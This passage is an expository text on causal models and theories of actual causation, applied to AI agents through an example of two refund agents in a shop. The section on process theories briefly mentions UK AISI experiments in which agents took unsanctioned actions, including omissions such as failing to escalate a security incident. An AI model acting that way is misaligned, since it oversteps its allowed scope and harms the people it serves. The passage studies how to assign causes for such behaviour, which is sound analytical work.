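The result also depends on which possible systems are included. If Enemy's stray shots destroy the target in even one of them, the process theory yields the arrow as well. Gebharter and Hüttemann support their claim with this case and a simpler one about two people who throw stones at a vase, where all three theories yield the same graph. These examples make robustness plausible for ordinary cases but do not prove it for every theory or every set of systems. The graph's insensitivity to detail also makes it hard to infer the cause of a single event from it.

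### What fixes the frequencies?

Step 2 relies on frequencies among all possible systems, and it is unclear what these frequencies could be. The laws of nature determine which missions are possible, but not what share of the possible generals give the order. If there are infinitely many possible systems, "most of them" has no meaning without a weighting. Frequencies among actual cases would avoid the problem, but Gebharter and Hüttemann deliberately go beyond actual cases because they want to know how the two levels are related in general.

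A partial reply is that the arrows depend only on which variables are independent given which others, and these independences are less sensitive to the weighting of systems than the frequencies are. If generals gave the order ten times as often, the detonation would still be independent of the order given what the hitman and the backup did. But some weightings do change the independences, such as one that favours systems in which generals give the order only when the bomb is well made.

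With an AI agent, part of the weighting comes from the language model, whose probabilities determine how often each response follows a given input. Researchers still choose how often each input occurs, as UK AISI's did when they decided how often to include a goal conflict.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions the Markov condition itself. In her best-known example, a factory process yields a chemical with probability 0.8, and yields a pollutant whenever it yields the chemical. The process is a common cause of both. If it screened them off from each other, they would occur together in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases, but they occur together in 80 per cent.

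A common reply is that the graph lacks a variable, such as whether the reaction took place. Once we know that, we learn nothing more about the pollutant from the chemical. Cartwright can respond that there may be no such intermediate event if the process is irreducibly random. Gerhard Schurz, one of several philosophers Gebharter and Hüttemann cite on this, revises the Markov condition to allow for irreducibly random causes.

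The same pattern occurs in AI agents, where it is easier to deal with because the software can record the missing variable. In a single response, agent A might send the refund command and also email the customer that the money is on its way. Among messages of the same kind, the command and the email would almost always occur together or not at all, although neither causes the other. The missing variable is the text of the response. Once we know that text, we learn nothing more about the command from the email.

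### An agent's full context

An agent acts in a sequence of steps, so we need a version of the Markov condition that applies to time. A state is Markov if, once we know it, nothing earlier helps to predict what comes next. For a language model's next action, such a state exists by construction, because the action depends only on the model's weights, the sampling settings, the random draw and the context, which is all the text the model currently receives. An earlier event in the run can affect the action only by affecting that text.

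*Attention as a Compass* (2025) treats a model's reasoning as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. The first state is the prompt, and each later state adds the latest step to the previous one. This covers what the model writes. To predict what its tools return, the state would also have to include the web pages, stock levels and other agents that the results depend on.

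Full contexts are a poor basis for statistics because long contexts rarely repeat. They can also be hard to learn from. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must memorise a fixed sequence of correct actions. A network that received only the current state mastered the task within 30,000 training steps, while one that received the full history of actions had still not reached the goal after 800,000.

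Researchers who study many runs often replace the agent's context with short labels. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), for example, assigns every tool call to a type of action and estimates how often each type follows each other type, pooling ten simulated worlds. These estimates can accurately record which actions follow which even if the labels are not Markov states, but they can mislead when used to predict what an agent will do next or what it would do in other circumstances.

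### When a summary keeps the Markov property

A label can omit information that determines the agent's next step. Suppose an agent retries a broken tool three times and then always gives up. In its logs, "give up" follows one in three "retry" labels, so a model that uses only the current label predicts that the agent will give up with probability 1/3 after any retry. But the actual probability is 0 after the first two retries and 1 after the third. Numbering the retries in the labels would correct the model's predictions.

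A Markov abstraction is a coarser description that drops detail but still satisfies the Markov condition. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition for agents that learn by trial and error and need a manageable description of their surroundings. Their abstraction groups detailed states, x, into coarse states, z. It is Markov if

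P(x | current z, earlier coarse states and actions) = P(x | current z)

The definition requires that, once we know the current coarse state, we can learn nothing more about the underlying detailed state from the history of coarse states and actions. The retry labels fail because we can tell from two earlier retries that the current one is the third. This is stricter than requiring only that we can predict the next coarse state. If we gave every step the same label, we could predict the next label perfectly, but the description would be useless.

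Allen and colleagues illustrate the failure with four states and two actions, where each action has a fixed result. When they merge two of the states, one action seems to lead from the merged state to another state with probability 0.5 if the agent acts at random. But anyone who remembers that the agent just came from that other state can predict with certainty that the action will lead back to it. The agent can also repeat the other action any number of times without leaving the merged state, so no fixed length of memory is always enough to predict the result.

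They prove that an abstraction is Markov if it meets two requirements for every policy that treats merged states alike:

- Two successive coarse states are as informative about the action taken between them as the detailed states are.
- Knowing the current coarse state changes the probability of the next detailed state by the same factor as it changes the probability of the next coarse state.

The four-state example meets the first requirement, so that one is not sufficient alone.

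A coarse model's probabilities can also depend on the agent's policy. The 0.5 in the example reflects how often a randomly acting agent occupies each of the two merged states, and a different policy would change it. Retraining an agent could likewise change how often "refund" follows "check tracking", even if the agent still read tracking pages the same way, because it might check different parcels.

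Anyone with enough runs can test whether labels are Markov. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps of a run into groups such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and applies two tests. One compares how long successful runs take with what the fitted chain predicts. The other checks whether adding the previous label improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated model.

In simulations where the next label depended on the last two, the timing test rejected the chain in none of 15 data sets, while the test on previous labels rejected it in all 15. A chain can therefore match how long agents take to succeed and still be wrong about how each step depends on earlier ones. These results validate the tests but do not establish that real agents' labels are Markov. The researchers used simulated and controlled data and left raw runs from the standard agent benchmarks for later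 work.

If the labels fail, a modeller can treat them as evidence of a hidden state. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) mentions this option for abstract labels of an agent's observations. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea, using an algorithm that looks for differences in what tends to happen next, so it can assign different states to two steps with the same label. With enough runs, it should separate a first retry from a third without anyone numbering the retries.

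### When a coarse model keeps the effects of interventions

A summary can predict an agent's next step correctly and still mislead us about what would happen if someone intervened. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model also gets interventions right. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, connect a detailed model L to a coarse model H by a function τ that translates every state of L into a state of H. There are then two ways to work out the coarse result of an intervention. One can intervene in L, let its equations run and translate the outcome. Alternatively, one can translate the intervention first and let H's equations run. H is an abstraction of L only if the results always match for the permitted interventions:

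τ(outcome of L under intervention i) = outcome of H under the translation of i

In the first example, 99 people vote on a proposal, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model contains every vote. The coarse model contains the winner and the vote totals for three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. Running an advertisement has the same meaning in both models. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because that one vote does not fix the group's total.

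In the refund shop, suppose we replace A and B with one variable N, the number of agents that send the refund command. The shop pays whenever N is at least 1, so this coarse model predicts refunds perfectly. It can represent blocking both agents (N = 0) or forcing both to act (N = 2), but not blocking A alone, because N could then be 0 or 1, depending on B. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such a change as only a partial intervention on the coarse variable. A manager deciding whether to switch off agent A therefore needs the model that keeps A and B separate.

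Restricting the permitted interventions makes it easier to find an abstraction but can make the test trivial. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. In their own definition, τ determines how interventions translate. The strictest version also requires that H allow every intervention on its own variables and that each coarse variable summarise a separate group of detailed ones. The shop model with N meets even this standard, so an abstraction can satisfy every formal requirement and still leave out the intervention that someone cares about.

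*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that we know the detailed model of a neural network perfectly, because it is the network's own computation. The hard part is finding a coarse model that matches it and that people can understand. The match is often imperfect, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines the abstraction error as the mismatch between the two ways of computing a result.

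One popular measure is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with activity from another input, and check how often the output matches the coarse model's prediction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that this measure tests only the coarse model's output, not its variables, mechanisms or graph. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that the network computes its answer the way the coarse model describes.

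*What is causal about causal models and representations?* argues that Beckers and Halpern's definition is itself too weak, because an abstraction that satisfies it can turn a model that is right about interventions into one that is wrong about them. The paper proposes to require directly that abstraction preserve correctness about interventions. To apply this requirement, one must first decide which real actions count as which interventions. At the refund shop, for example, one would have to decide that switching off the agents' shared refund tool does not count as blocking A.

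## Theories of what caused a particular outcome

Under the but-for test, the simplest theory of actual causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. In a structural causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and some intervention that changes X prevents the outcome. If only agent A sends the refund command for an order, A's command is a but-for cause of the refund, because the shop would not have paid without it. Many legal texts still officially endorse the test (Beckers 2020, *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*), although its faults have long been known.

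This test can give the wrong answer when an outcome has a backup cause. On the order where the payment system executed A's command and discarded B's as a duplicate, the shop would still have paid the refund if either command alone had been missing, so by this test neither agent caused it. This is a case of preemption, in which A's command caused the refund and prevented B's command from causing it instead.

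Now suppose that the payment system runs once every evening and pays one refund for each order that has at least one refund command, regardless of how many commands there are or which came first. Either command would have been enough on its own, and neither stops the other from taking effect, so this is overdetermination. The but-for test again identifies no cause, although most people would now say that both commands were causes, not only A's.

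Most theorists agree that every but-for cause is a cause, but think there are other causes too. Their theories differ mainly in how they identify these other causes.

### Halpern's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced it with a simpler one. On the 2015 definition, C = c (one event or several together) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

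1. C = c and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is an alternative setting c′ for C, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not occur under do(C = c′, W = w*), where w* stands for the values that the variables in W actually had.
3. C is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition tests whether the outcome depended on C. When W is empty, this is the but-for test. Otherwise, the test holds fixed certain facts about how events unfolded, known as the witness.

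To handle preemption, the model must include whose command the system executed. Halpern and Pearl's own example is about two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, and the model has variables for whose rock hits. The equivalent variables at the shop are AH, whether the system executes A's command, and BH, whether it executes B's:

AH := A
BH := B ∧ ¬AH
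R := AH ∨ BH

The sign "∧" means "and", and "¬" means "not", so the system executes B's command only if B sent one and the system has not executed A's. On the actual order, A = 1, B = 1, AH = 1, BH = 0 and R = 1. The table shows what happens when we change each agent's action.

| Change | Held at its actual value | AH | BH | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
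| B = 0 | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 0 | AH = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The witness in the second row shows that A's command is a cause of the refund. B's command has no such witness, because the system executes A's command whatever B does, and the refund still happens when other variables are held at their actual values.

The second row describes a situation nobody expects to happen, in which B sends the only command and the system ignores it. The modeller imagines it to isolate the route by which the refund came about, though a critic may ask whether a modeller is entitled to choose variables for this purpose.

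The same method works for automated decisions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male loan applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and better credit would not have helped her because the bank would not have looked at it. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she would have received the loan had she been a man. Her gender therefore caused the rejection, and no witness makes her credit a cause.

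### Why the versions disagree about overdetermination

The equation R := A ∨ B is enough to model the evening batch, since the order of commands makes no difference. If we set A to 0 and hold B at its actual value of 1, the shop still pays the refund, so A's command is not a cause under the 2015 definition. The same is true of B's. Setting both to 0 removes the refund, so the two commands together are the cause. Halpern calls each command "part of a cause" and later suggested treating such parts as causes.

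Under the 2005 definition, each command is individually a cause of the refund, because a witness may include values that variables did not actually have. We can therefore suppose that B sent nothing, in which case the refund depends on A's command.

This freedom creates a problem in the preemption case, because we could suppose that A sent nothing and conclude that B's discarded command was a cause. The 2005 definition therefore also requires that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome still occurs when only some of the imagined changes are made, and when any of the other variables return to their actual values. B's command fails this condition because, if A sends nothing and BH returns to its actual value of 0, the shop does not pay even though B sent the command. The 2015 definition does not need this condition because its witnesses hold variables only at their actual values.

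Allowing imagined values also makes the verdict depend on which values were possible. Halpern cites an example from Jonathan Livengood in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. On the 2005 definition, the 17 votes for the winner are causes of the victory and the 2 votes for the loser are not. But if we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the votes for the loser become causes as well. We can now imagine that eight of the winner's supporters voted for the third candidate instead. If one of the loser's supporters had then done the same, the third candidate would have tied with the winner at 9 votes each. On the 2015 definition, votes for the loser are not causes.

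The 2015 definition also distinguishes two arrangements that the 2005 definition treats alike. If the shop paid only when both agents sent the command, each command would be a but-for cause of the payment, and so a cause by itself. When either command is enough, only the two commands together are a cause.

But minimality can exclude too much. Suppose B always copies A (B := A), and either command is enough to trigger the refund. Without A's command there would be no refund, so A's command is a cause by itself. The pair is therefore not minimal, and B's command is not part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) objected to a similar verdict about a gang leader who shoots a victim and orders obedient followers to shoot too. Any one shot would have killed the victim, but only the leader counts as a cause, a verdict they call "a morally intolerable result". The problem could easily arise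 in a system where a lead agent acts and also instructs others, because the 2015 definition counts a subordinate as part of the cause only if it might have refused.

### Paths and redundancy ranges

In 2001, Christopher Hitchcock proposed testing one causal path at a time. On his definition, X is a cause of Y if Y would depend on X along some path with every variable off that path held at its actual value. Halpern has a counterexample that applies to the shop. Suppose that both agents refund every false claim and no honest message. A false claim is then a but-for cause of the refund, and it acts through two paths, one for each agent. To test the path through A, we hold B at 1, but then the shop pays regardless of what A does. The path through B fails in the same way, so the false claim is not a cause under Hitchcock's definition.

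James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* avoids this by using what Hitchcock called a redundancy range, which is the values that off-path variables could take without changing the outcome, given the actual value of the candidate cause. Woodward counts a candidate as a cause if the outcome depends on it along some path for at least one combination of values in that range. In the example, B = 0 is in the range because A would still refund the false claim. With B at 0, the refund depends on the claim through A, so the claim is a cause. Each command in the evening batch is a cause for a similar reason.

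However, the definition counts too many causes in the preemption case. When we test B's command, AH = 0 is in the redundancy range, because the system would have executed B's command instead and the shop would still have paid. With AH at 0, the refund depends on B, so B's discarded command counts as a cause alongside the one that the system executed.

### Sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright starts from sufficiency instead. Under his NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") definition, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. The definition is meant to handle overdetermination, as in the evening batch, where A's command and B's command are each sufficient alone, so both are causes.

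Wright does not count the discarded command as a cause because he requires causal sufficiency, which means that every step from cause to effect follows a causal law whose conditions were all met. B's command leads to a refund only if the system has not executed A's, and that condition was not met. Wright is sceptical of formal accounts that use structural equations, but Beckers argues that such equations can express exactly the causal laws that Wright's definition needs.

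Sufficiency alone still counts too many events as causes. Suppose an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The two tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Flipping the switch was sufficient for the train to arrive by that route, but few people would say that it caused the arrival.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, deals with this by adding a contrast. On this definition, X = x caused Y = y if we can find some other facts of the case, W, and a network of variables, N, leading from X to Y, such that:

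- X = x and W together guarantee Y = y along N, whatever values all remaining variables take.
- For some other value x′, X = x′ and W would not guarantee Y = y along N or any part of it.

The switch fails the second condition, because leaving it alone would also have guaranteed the arrival. Each command in the evening batch passes, because it guarantees a refund whatever the other agent does. The command of an agent that always copies another also passes.

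Beckers reached this definition by combining six notions of sufficiency with two notions of necessity and comparing the twelve resulting definitions. One of the twelve is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, so Halpern's account is also a sufficiency account. It uses a weaker notion of sufficiency, which requires the outcome to follow only when nobody interferes with the remaining variables. The 2001 and 2005 definitions are not equivalent to any of the twelve.

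The contrast also creates a problem. Suppose that A sends nothing and the shop pays because of B's command. Suppose also that the system executes A's commands only when A's login is valid, and that the model has a variable for the login's validity. A's silence and B's command together guarantee the refund through B. If A had sent a command, we would also need to know whether the login was valid to determine which command the system would execute. A's silence therefore counts as a cause of the refund under the 2021 definition. Beckers later described a case of the same form, in which Suzy doesn't throw her rock, and called the result undesirable.

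The definition even allows causes that could never make a difference to the outcome. For example, calm messages might go to one refund desk and angry ones to either of two others, depending on the day, with all three desks paying refunds. A calm tone guarantees that the message reaches a particular desk and so leads to a refund, whereas an angry tone does not by itself determine the desk. Under the definition, a calm tone is therefore a cause of the refund, although no intervention on other variables would make the refund depend on tone. Beckers gives an abstract version of this case and finds either verdict on causation plausible.

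The table shows which commands count as causes on each definition.

| Definition | Either command is enough | The system executes A's first | B always copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither | Neither | A's |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2005 | Each | A's | Each |
| Modified, 2015 | Only the pair | A's | A's |
| Redundancy range | Each | Each | Each |
| Contrastive sufficiency, 2021 | Each | A's | Each |

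### Physical processes

The process theory requires an unbroken physical process from cause to effect, so it handles preemption easily. We can follow A's command through the payment system to the customer's account, and we find that B's command stopped at the check for duplicates. We don't need to imagine a system that ignores its only command. Similar reasoning also gives the right answer about Alice because, as Urbaniak and colleagues point out, her credit transmitted no influence to the bank's decision.

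Omissions and preventions are much harder to handle with a process theory. Such a theory could not connect Billy to the bombing of the target. If an agent switches off a fraud check that would have stopped a refund, any investigator would want to include that action among the causes, but the theory excludes it because no process connects the action to the refund. Several of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's experiments were omissions, such as failing to send an email or to escalate a security incident. Under a strict process theory, none of these could be a cause of the harm that followed.

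### Defaults and norms

Every definition that relies on equations alone also has to treat cases with the same equations alike, even when people judge them differently. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and has not poisoned it, and the drinker survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, and both conditions hold, so the case has the same form as R := A ∨ B with both commands sent. If each command caused the refund, then the antidote caused the survival. Most people accept that each command caused the refund but deny that the antidote caused the survival.

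In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded from such mismatches that causation must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of defaults, or what normally happens. In a later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, a witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote could be a cause only if we imagine that the assassin poisoned the coffee. That situation is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

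Without the normality condition, the 2015 definition excludes the antidote as a cause, but it gives the wrong answer in another version of the story. In this version, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote and the assassin wants to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the drinker dies. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause of survival, although the bodyguard only neutralised a danger that the antidote had created. The normality condition excludes the scenario in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, because the assassin planned to use poison only if the antidote was already there.

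This condition can also remove correct verdicts. In the witness that makes A's command a cause of the refund, the payment system receives one valid command and ignores it. If we rank that situation as less normal than the actual one, A's command no longer counts as a cause. Anyone who uses defaults must therefore decide what is normal, and there may be little basis for deciding that with a new kind of software.

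Considering normality does not always help. Suppose both railway tracks are blocked and the engineer flips the switch. On the 2005 definition, the flip caused the train not to arrive, because if the left-hand track had been clear, the train would have needed the other setting to arrive. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the normality condition does not exclude this witness.

### When agents choose at random

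The definitions so far assume that every intervention has exactly one result once we fix the exogenous terms, including an agent's random draws. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops this assumption and lets an equation give a set of possible values. If agent A sometimes sends the command and sometimes does not, its equation is A ∈ {0, 1}.

In a counterfactual in such a model, an agent acts as it actually did if its input is the same. If its input changes, it could take any of its possible actions. The outcome depends on an event if the outcome might have been different had the event been different.

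In cases of preemption, the outcome still doesn't depend on its cause in this way, since the system would certainly have executed B's command if A had sent nothing. Beckers therefore looks for dependence in simplified versions of the model. We simplify a model by removing arrows and leaving open what they would have determined. If we remove the arrow from BH to R, the shop still pays when the system executes A's command, but it may or may not pay otherwise. In this simplified model, the refund might not have happened if A had sent nothing, so A's command is an actual cause.

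The definition lets us remove an arrow only if doing so leaves no path between the two variables it connected and preserves all dependences that held in the actual case. In this model, every permitted simplification cuts B off from the refund, so B's command is not a cause. The definition agrees with the 2021 one on all the examples that Beckers discussed there, and it avoids the mistake about the silent agent. Beckers defends it by arguing that the purpose of statements about actual causes is to help people learn and communicate a causal model, rather than by relying on intuitions about examples.

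However, the word "might" sets a low standard. Suppose A alone handles an order, the message contains a false claim, and A sends the command. If A refunds some honest messages and not others, an honest message might have led to no refund, so the false claim is an actual cause. This would be true if A refunded 99 per cent of honest messages, or even if it refunded honest messages more often than false claims.

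The same is true of the greeting at the top of the message, if the model has an arrow from the greeting to A. Almost any change in wording slightly alters a language model's probabilities, so nearly everything in the agent's context could count as a cause of what it did. A useful definition for such agents needs to take probabilities into account, and Beckers leaves that extension to future work.

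### Adding probabilities

One way to add probabilities is to keep a definition of actual cause and assign probabilities to the facts we do not know. Suppose the shop's logs do not record which command the system executed, but the system executes A's first on 70 per cent of orders where both agents send one. If nothing else distinguishes this order, the probability that A's command was the actual cause is 0.7. This figure describes our uncertainty about what happened, not how much A's command contributed to the outcome.

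Uncertainty about what happened is different from chance in what would have happened. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) shows that chance events in the actual and imagined situations can be independent, identical or anything in between. Structural causal models assume they are identical, since both situations share the same exogenous terms. When an agent acts at random, we have to decide how much of the randomness to carry over to the imagined situation, and we can't determine this from the observed frequencies.

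Urbaniak and colleagues propose a graded measure called probabilistic causal impact. The method repeatedly draws a set of candidate causes, a witness and some alternative values at random. For each draw, it estimates whether the outcome would persist if the candidates were left as they were, and whether it would change under the alternative values. The score is an average over the draws. Halpern's definition requires only one witness that reveals a dependence, whereas this score also reflects how many of the weighted possibilities reveal one. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause on Halpern's definition.

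They test the measure on a version of the bank that checks the credit of 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and sometimes overrides the result. Alice's gender should score higher than her credit, and it does when the measure includes witnesses, but without them her credit scores higher. However, the analyst chooses how to weight the candidates, witnesses and alternatives, so two analysts could give the same event different scores. The method also requires a causal model that can already simulate counterfactual outcomes.

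### The cost of finding causes

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. We can quickly check a proposed witness, which is a set of variables to hold fixed, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The worst case involves trying every possible set. In a run with 40 yes-or-no events before the outcome, each event has 2³⁹ possible witness sets, or about 550 billion. The corresponding problems for the 2001 and 2005 definitions belong to classes that computer scientists believe are harder still.

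Approximate methods search only the promising possibilities. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents one that keeps a limited number of interventions at each step, using a rule of thumb to estimate how close each comes to removing the outcome. A second algorithm uses the causal graph to avoid searching all variables at once. It searches the outcome's direct causes first, then works backwards through their causes.

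The algorithms were tested on a simulation in which several attackers try to obtain a master key from a computer system. The graph-based algorithm found every actual cause in about 0.02 seconds with two attackers, 0.15 seconds with five and 1.23 seconds with ten. The model with ten attackers has 113 variables.

In a noisy version, where each variable sometimes took the wrong value, the researchers treated an intervention as removing the outcome if the outcome then occurred less than 65 per cent of the time. Sampling uncertain cases more heavily than clear ones reduced the number of model evaluations by up to 37 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. However, the correct answers came from the version without noise, so the experiment tested whether the method can identify causes despite occasional errors. That is a different problem from finding the causes of a choice that was itself random.

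The graph-based algorithm also depends heavily on the graph including every true arrow. Given the correct graph, it found exactly the right causes in all 300 small random models tested. When up to one parent was removed from each variable, it did so in only 40 per cent of them. Adding a false parent to each variable slowed the search but left the results correct. An investigator who is unsure whether one step of a run influenced another should therefore keep the arrow between them.

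Urbaniak and colleagues compared their sampling method with an exhaustive search for actual causes, giving each an hour on inexpensive hardware. The exhaustive search ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling reached 73 to 145 variables, depending on the test, and still identified the right causes 85 per cent of the time at 89. Its main weakness is that it can miss a cause that has only a few witnesses. In the worst case, finding such a cause by sampling may take as much computation as an exhaustive search.

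These speeds depend on the model being quick to evaluate. Reyd and colleagues' search with ten attackers needed about 60,000 evaluations but took little more than a second, because each evaluation only involved solving simple equations. If each evaluation meant rerunning an AI agent for one minute, the same search would take about six weeks, even without repeating runs to average out the agent's randomness.

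## Why a correct general model can leave the actual cause open

The equation R := A ∨ B correctly predicts whether the refund shop will pay on any order. Gebharter and Hüttemann use an equation of this form to argue that a general model can be right about every case it covers without determining what caused the outcome in each. Their own example is two people who throw stones at a vase, and they write the equation in arithmetic. For the shop it becomes

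R = A + B − AB

If only one agent sends the refund command, R is 1. If both do, R is 1 + 1 − 1, which is also 1.

Now take three orders on which both agents send the command. On Monday's order, the payment system executes A's command and discards B's as a duplicate. On Tuesday's, it executes B's and discards A's. Wednesday's order goes into an evening batch, which makes a single payment in response to both commands. The argument then runs as follows:

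1. A general model keeps only the dependencies that all the cases it covers share.
2. The three orders share the equation R = A + B − AB, and A, B and R equal 1 on each of them.
3. The orders differ in what caused the refund. It was A's command on Monday, B's on Tuesday and both on Wednesday.
4. So no rule that uses only the model and the values of its variables can be right about all three orders.

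The conclusion follows because a rule given the same input must return the same answer. The equation distinguishes A from B only by name, so a reasonable rule will treat them alike and give the wrong answer for both Monday and Tuesday. Woodward's definition, which Gebharter and Hüttemann use as their test case, counts both commands as causes every time, so it is right only about Wednesday.

Building a separate model for each kind of order does not help. If A's command always arrived first, the shop would still pay whenever at least one agent sent a command, so the equation would be the same. The cause is still open even though we know exactly what the shop would have paid without A's command, without B's and without either. In Pearl's clinical trial, by contrast, we could not tell whether Joe would have lived without the treatment.

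One could use the but-for test to argue that the three orders do not differ in what caused the refund. On that test, neither agent's command caused the refund on any of them, so a single rule is right for all three. This also means denying that A's command caused Monday's refund, even though the payment system carried out that command. The denial makes no difference if the shop only wants to prevent losses, because it would have had to block both agents on each order to keep its money. It matters more if different companies supply the two agents and the shop wants one of them to pay for Monday's loss.

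### Adding what the model left out

One reply is that the model needs more variables. If we add BH, which represents whether the system executes B's command, Halpern's 2015 definition correctly identifies A's command as the cause of Monday's refund. On Wednesday, B's command takes effect whatever A does, so the richer model for that day has different equations, which reflect the different cause.

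Gebharter and Hüttemann accept that adding detail to the model can work, but they find it "a bit ad hoc". A modeller who already knows that A's command caused the refund can see which variable to add. Someone who has only the general model can't, and there are many ways of adding detail, not all of which help. For example, the shop might add when each agent sent its command. If a network delay then made the later command arrive first, a model in which the command sent earlier always causes the refund would give the wrong agent as the cause.

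This objection is weaker than it looks for a payment system, because it conflates knowing what happened with knowing what caused what. The system can record "executed" or "discarded" beside each command when processing it, for accounting and long before anyone asks why the shop lost money, whereas nobody keeps such a record of stones flying at a vase. Investigators with different theories of causation would read the same entry. Still, Gebharter and Hüttemann are right that the entry is information about this particular order, and that nobody could have derived it from the general model.

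A log can also contain thousands of entries, so the modeller needs a principle for choosing which to make variables. *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, Jenn McDonald's two-part study of how philosophers use these models, distinguishes full from partial mediation. A variable added between a cause and an effect fully mediates if all of the cause's direct influence on the effect now runs through it, and partially mediates if the cause also keeps some direct influence. McDonald argues that a model must include every variable that would partially mediate between variables already in it. Dmitri Gallow requires only that modellers not remove such a variable once they have included it. Both allow modellers to leave out full mediators.

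On Monday's order, BH partially mediates between A and R, because A's command prevents the system from executing B's and also leads directly to a refund. So the model must include BH. The modeller may leave out a variable for whether the system executes A's command, since it would only pass on A's influence. On Wednesday's order, neither command affects what happens to the other, so the original three variables are enough. A modeller can apply this principle without first deciding which agent caused the refund, and this answers much of the complaint about ad hoc variables.

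The reply works less well inside an agent. Suppose agent A's context contains two instructions, each enough to make it send the command. The equation is again R = A + B − AB, but A and B now stand for the instructions instead of the agents. No log marks one instruction as "executed" and the other as "discarded". Researchers can record the language model's internal activity, but they would have to interpret it before they could use it as BH. They can therefore often use logs to establish which command moved the money, but much less often to establish why an agent issued it.

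### Which model is apt for a case

McDonald's study divides any definition of actual causation that uses causal models into three parts: a "recipe" for reading causes off a model, such as Halpern's definition; an account of which models are apt, meaning suitable for the case; and a way to combine apt models that disagree. McDonald notes that Hitchcock and Woodward count something as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model, so they need to exclude models that show causes where there are none. Hall requires it to be a cause in every apt model, and so needs to exclude models that miss real causes.

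Everyone in this debate agrees that an apt model's equations must be true of the case. They also agree that each variable must have exactly one true value in each case, and that different variables must represent distinct things that could occur together.

Whether these requirements are met depends on what counts as possible in the model. Suppose the payment system's log has a single column for the command it executed, with the entry "A", "B" or "none". A modeller could represent this column as one variable, H, instead of using separate yes-or-no variables for the two commands. The shop pays unless H is "none". If we remove A's command from Monday's order, the shop still pays, whether H changes to "B" or we hold it at "A". So A's command by itself is no longer a cause on Halpern's definition, and only the two commands together are. Both models come from the same log and correctly predict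 what the shop pays, but they imply different causes.

McDonald illustrates the same difficulty with an engineer who switches a train onto another track that later rejoins the first. If there can be only one train, the two tracks cannot both be occupied, so a single variable should describe the occupation of both, and flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive. If there could have been a second train, each track gets its own variable, and flipping the switch did cause the arrival. McDonald uses the term "modal profile" for a specification of how a situation could have gone.

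Most people would deny that the switch caused the arrival, so they seem to hold the number of trains fixed. Doing the same for the shop means assuming that the system can never execute two commands for one order. That assumption leads to a model with the single variable H, in which A's command was not a cause. Engineers could find out whether duplicate payments ever occur, but this would not settle whether A's command was a cause. It is hard to believe that making the duplicate check perfectly reliable would stop A's command from being the cause of Monday's refund.

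Some of these choices may reflect the modeller's interests. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, since anyone can in principle check them by intervening. They regard the choice of variables, and therefore judgements of actual causation, as partly subjective. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road for an accident, while a sociologist blames the nearby pub and a psychologist blames the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable given suitable variables. Some models are still better than others, and Halpern and Hitchcock expect a lawyer who blames faulty brakes to be able to defend the model behind that claim.

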